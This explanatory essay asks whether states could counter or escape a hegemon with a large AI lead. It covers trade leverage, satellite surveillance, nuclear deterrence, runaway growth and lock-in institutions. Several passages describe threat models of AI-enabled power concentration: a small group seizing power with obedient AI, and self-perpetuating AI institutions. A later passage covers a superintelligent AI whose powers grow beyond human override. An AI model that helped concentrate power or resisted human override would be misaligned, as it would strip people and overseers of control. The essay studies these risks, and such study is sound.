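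Other countries may not be able to rely on withholding what a leading country needs, because the leader could use AI to replace it. Forethought imagines that the United States already produces more than half of the world's output and suddenly stops trading, and that every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. At 3% growth a year, American output would take about 37 years to recover. If it doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. A president who would never accept a 37-year recovery might accept a 19-month one, or avoid most of the loss by reducing trade gradually.

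Counter-leverage would therefore be strongest before the leader had automated much of its industry. That gives the Netherlands or Taiwan a reason to bargain early. But an early threat would also encourage the leader to start building its own supply.

### Concealment against AI-read satellite images

India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests stayed hidden partly because nobody analysed the satellite pictures in time. AI that examined every picture as it arrived could prevent that delay. It could also compare images over months and detect that heavy equipment always returned to the same place by dawn.

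A state hiding its activities could use AI too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technologies that help a state hide nuclear work and those that help others detect it. In a simulation where AI improves concealment rapidly while inspectors upgrade their tools in steps, it becomes increasingly uncertain whether detection would keep up. That result depends heavily on the assumed rates of progress, and a hegemon with much better AI than its target might upgrade faster than an international agency.

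Whether a state could hide its AI work also depends on what it needs to hide. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, so it would be hard to hide from satellites even without AI to analyse the images. A copy of an open model fits on ordinary disks, so a government could probably hide it more easily than the computers needed to run it at scale.

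A dominant power cannot always prevent what it detects. Washington expected Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test but could not stop it. Better surveillance would deprive weaker states of surprise, but the dominant power would still need an effective threat to stop them.

### Automated labour and the need for allies

Dominant powers have often held back because they needed other people's cooperation. The United States wanted a base in Iceland, other governments' votes against loans to India, and Guatemalan officers who would abandon Árbenz. If AI and robots could do the work of soldiers, analysts and police, a dominant power would need fewer allies and local collaborators.

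Automated police would make it easier for a dominant power to replace a disobedient government. Stalin could not find enough Yugoslavs willing to overthrow Tito, but a future hegemon with such police might need only a handful of people to sign the decrees. None of the writers on AI discussed here applies this point to cases like Yugoslavia's, so it remains an inference.

AI could also weaken the divisions within a dominant power that other states have exploited. India got relief from sanctions because American farmers, exporters and Indian-Americans lobbied Congress. Forethought considers a scenario in which a small group seizes power in the United States with the help of obedient AI, then blocks trade that would help other countries catch up. Such a group would have less reason to listen to domestic lobbies. A comment on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape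 Velocity* suggests that copies of one AI could probably coordinate better than people, which would remove a limit on how large an organisation can usefully grow.

There are good arguments that some of the old escape routes would survive. Robots take time to build, and software cannot replace a military base's location. American companies would still compete for foreign customers. Forethought also expects many Americans to dislike a policy that shut other democracies out of trade and made the United States poorer. These pressures could last a long time if elected governments and ordinary courts stayed in control, but they would protect foreigners only indirectly, through decisions Americans made for their own reasons.

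### Whether coalitions could form in time

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation* uses "escape velocity" for the point at which a country or company gains power faster than those it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. It argues that Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan succeeded at first by moving quickly, then lost when their expansion slowed and coalitions formed against them. The United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Nazi Germany despite their hostility to each other. A transition to superintelligence that took ten years would therefore be much less likely to produce a hegemon than a fast one.

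The historical examples support this only in part. Europe's great powers did not all fight Napoleon together until 1813, 14 years after he took power, and Hitler brought the Soviet Union and the United States into the war against him by attacking one and declaring war on the other. A country that grew rich from AI without invading anyone might never provoke such an alliance. Its neighbours could argue for years about whether it was a threat or a good trading partner.

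Some coalitions would be too weak to resist a dominant AI power. All other countries together have much less AI computing power than the United States. They could combine their money, chip factories and minerals, but they would need time to turn these into computing power. In the 1956 Suez crisis, Britain also had friends and assets, but it ran out of time within weeks.

### What nuclear weapons would still protect

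If a country can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, even a much stronger enemy has reason to leave it alone. In 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the two security analysts say that AI probably will not remove this protection, but that if it did, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to coerce and dominate its enemies.

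AI might remove the protection that nuclear weapons give. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that AI could make warheads, missiles and submarines easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons could attack them and their command systems very quickly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large lead in AI could upset mutual deterrence.

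Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each one, and it could not safely rehearse the attack. But the weapons might not fail independently. A flaw in a shared communications system could disable many at once, and AI might be good at finding such flaws.

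Governments are also slow to replace nuclear forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first submarine in a new class of American missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up research, a rival might find weaknesses in a submarine fleet faster than a government could replace it.

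If deterrence holds, no country has an overwhelming military lead over a nuclear-armed state, but a dominant power can still have a great deal of leverage over one. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1956, and they didn't help it against a run on the pound. India's nuclear weapons could likewise stop a hegemon from conquering it without forcing the hegemon to sell India its best AI. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most others would rely on a nuclear-armed ally's willingness to risk its own cities.

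### Could one country outgrow the rest?

An overwhelming lead could also be economic. Under ordinary growth, two economies that expand at the same rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

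Here Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose two economies do not trade, and the larger one starts with 60% of their combined output and grows at 3% a year at first. Under the equation, the smaller one begins growing at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
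|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 25 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives infinite output a few months later, so no real economy could follow it for long. It shows only that a modest initial lead could become very large if growth worked this way. Forethought says most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others. If the rest of the world traded freely, it would grow as one large economy, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow it. Forethought thinks the United States, which has about a quarter, could pass half by leading in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would take the American share to about 70%. A quarter share can't rise eightfold, so Forethought presumably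 multiplies the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

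Members of such a bloc would have to worry about being left behind themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might stop the first group from forming. Forethought expects that a shared ideology, or AI that makes promises easier to enforce, would reduce the fear. Even then, a small ally that left could lose the bloc's growth as well as its protection.

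### Outlasting a hegemon that does not decline

Hungary outlasted Soviet dominance. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could make such waiting useless, because AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years.

Past regimes fell to foreign invasion, the deaths of their leaders, new technology or revolts by their own soldiers, and one argument is that AI could weaken or remove each of these causes. An institution could store its goals digitally, with many copies and error correction, so that they did not change by accident. It could staff itself with AI systems that had those goals, test them constantly and reset any that drifted. If it also had uncontested economic and military dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from emerging.

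Surveillance on this scale would be expensive at first. In 2022, eight advanced Nvidia chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden and colleagues think these chips could do at least roughly as much computing as a human brain. At that price, one AI watcher for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the cost to about $2.3 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping its reach.

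They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. They also start with an institution that is already dominant, so their argument cannot show that a national lead would become permanent. It does give a good reason to doubt that an overwhelming lead would fade as past empires did.

Forethought suggests that a country far ahead on technology could also prolong its advantage by claiming most of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. The country would eventually run out of discoveries and others would catch up, but its advantage could survive long after that if it had already claimed the energy.

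### Who could enforce a right to leave?

Governments could try to preserve a way out by agreement, and the most modest kind would guarantee access to the leader's AI. A customer can enforce such an agreement under a narrow lead by switching to another supplier, but under a restricted lead it needs leverage of its own or help from the leader's courts. A copy of the model in the customer's own data centre would be safer than a promise of access, at least until the next version came out.

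Shared control would go further. Several states could jointly own the largest data centres and require each other's consent for important decisions. But formal shares can overstate a member's real control, as Britain found in 1956 when its IMF loan depended on Washington. The location of the data centres would also matter, because the host government could send in its police. A veto would protect members only from what the others did with the shared system. To leave, a member would need a working copy of the system and the computers to run it.

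Time-limited powers would expire unless other states renewed them. Rost discusses the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused.

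Rost argues that these conditions would fail for a superintelligent AI with authority over people. A legal right to override it would mean little if nobody could use it in practice. The AI's powers would also tend to grow, because legislatures would hand more work to a system that did it well and would find it hard to take powers back after a crisis. He thinks republican theory has no good account of how people could control an AI that governs them and is permanently more capable than they are.

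Rost does not apply this argument to hegemons, and it fits them imperfectly. Officials in a weaker state can understand the hegemon's officials, but they are at a disadvantage in their tools, which they might copy or replace. Rost's problem would arise between states only if the hegemon's lead were permanent, or if the hegemon let AI make decisions that no person could follow. His point about overrides applies more widely, though. A treaty that expires after five years will not limit a hegemon unless somebody can make the hegemon stop when it expires.

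Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states could design AI systems to embody a compromise between them, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. Such systems could make even the strongest state keep the agreement. But they would also be more powerful than any of the states, and people would face the difficulty Rost describes.

All of these arrangements are easiest to enforce when the leader is only slightly ahead and other states still have alternatives, which is also when those states need the protection least. If they wait until the leader is far ahead, they will have little to offer in exchange for a right to leave. A country that is unsure whether it or its rival will win has more reason to agree to such terms, because they would protect it if it lost.
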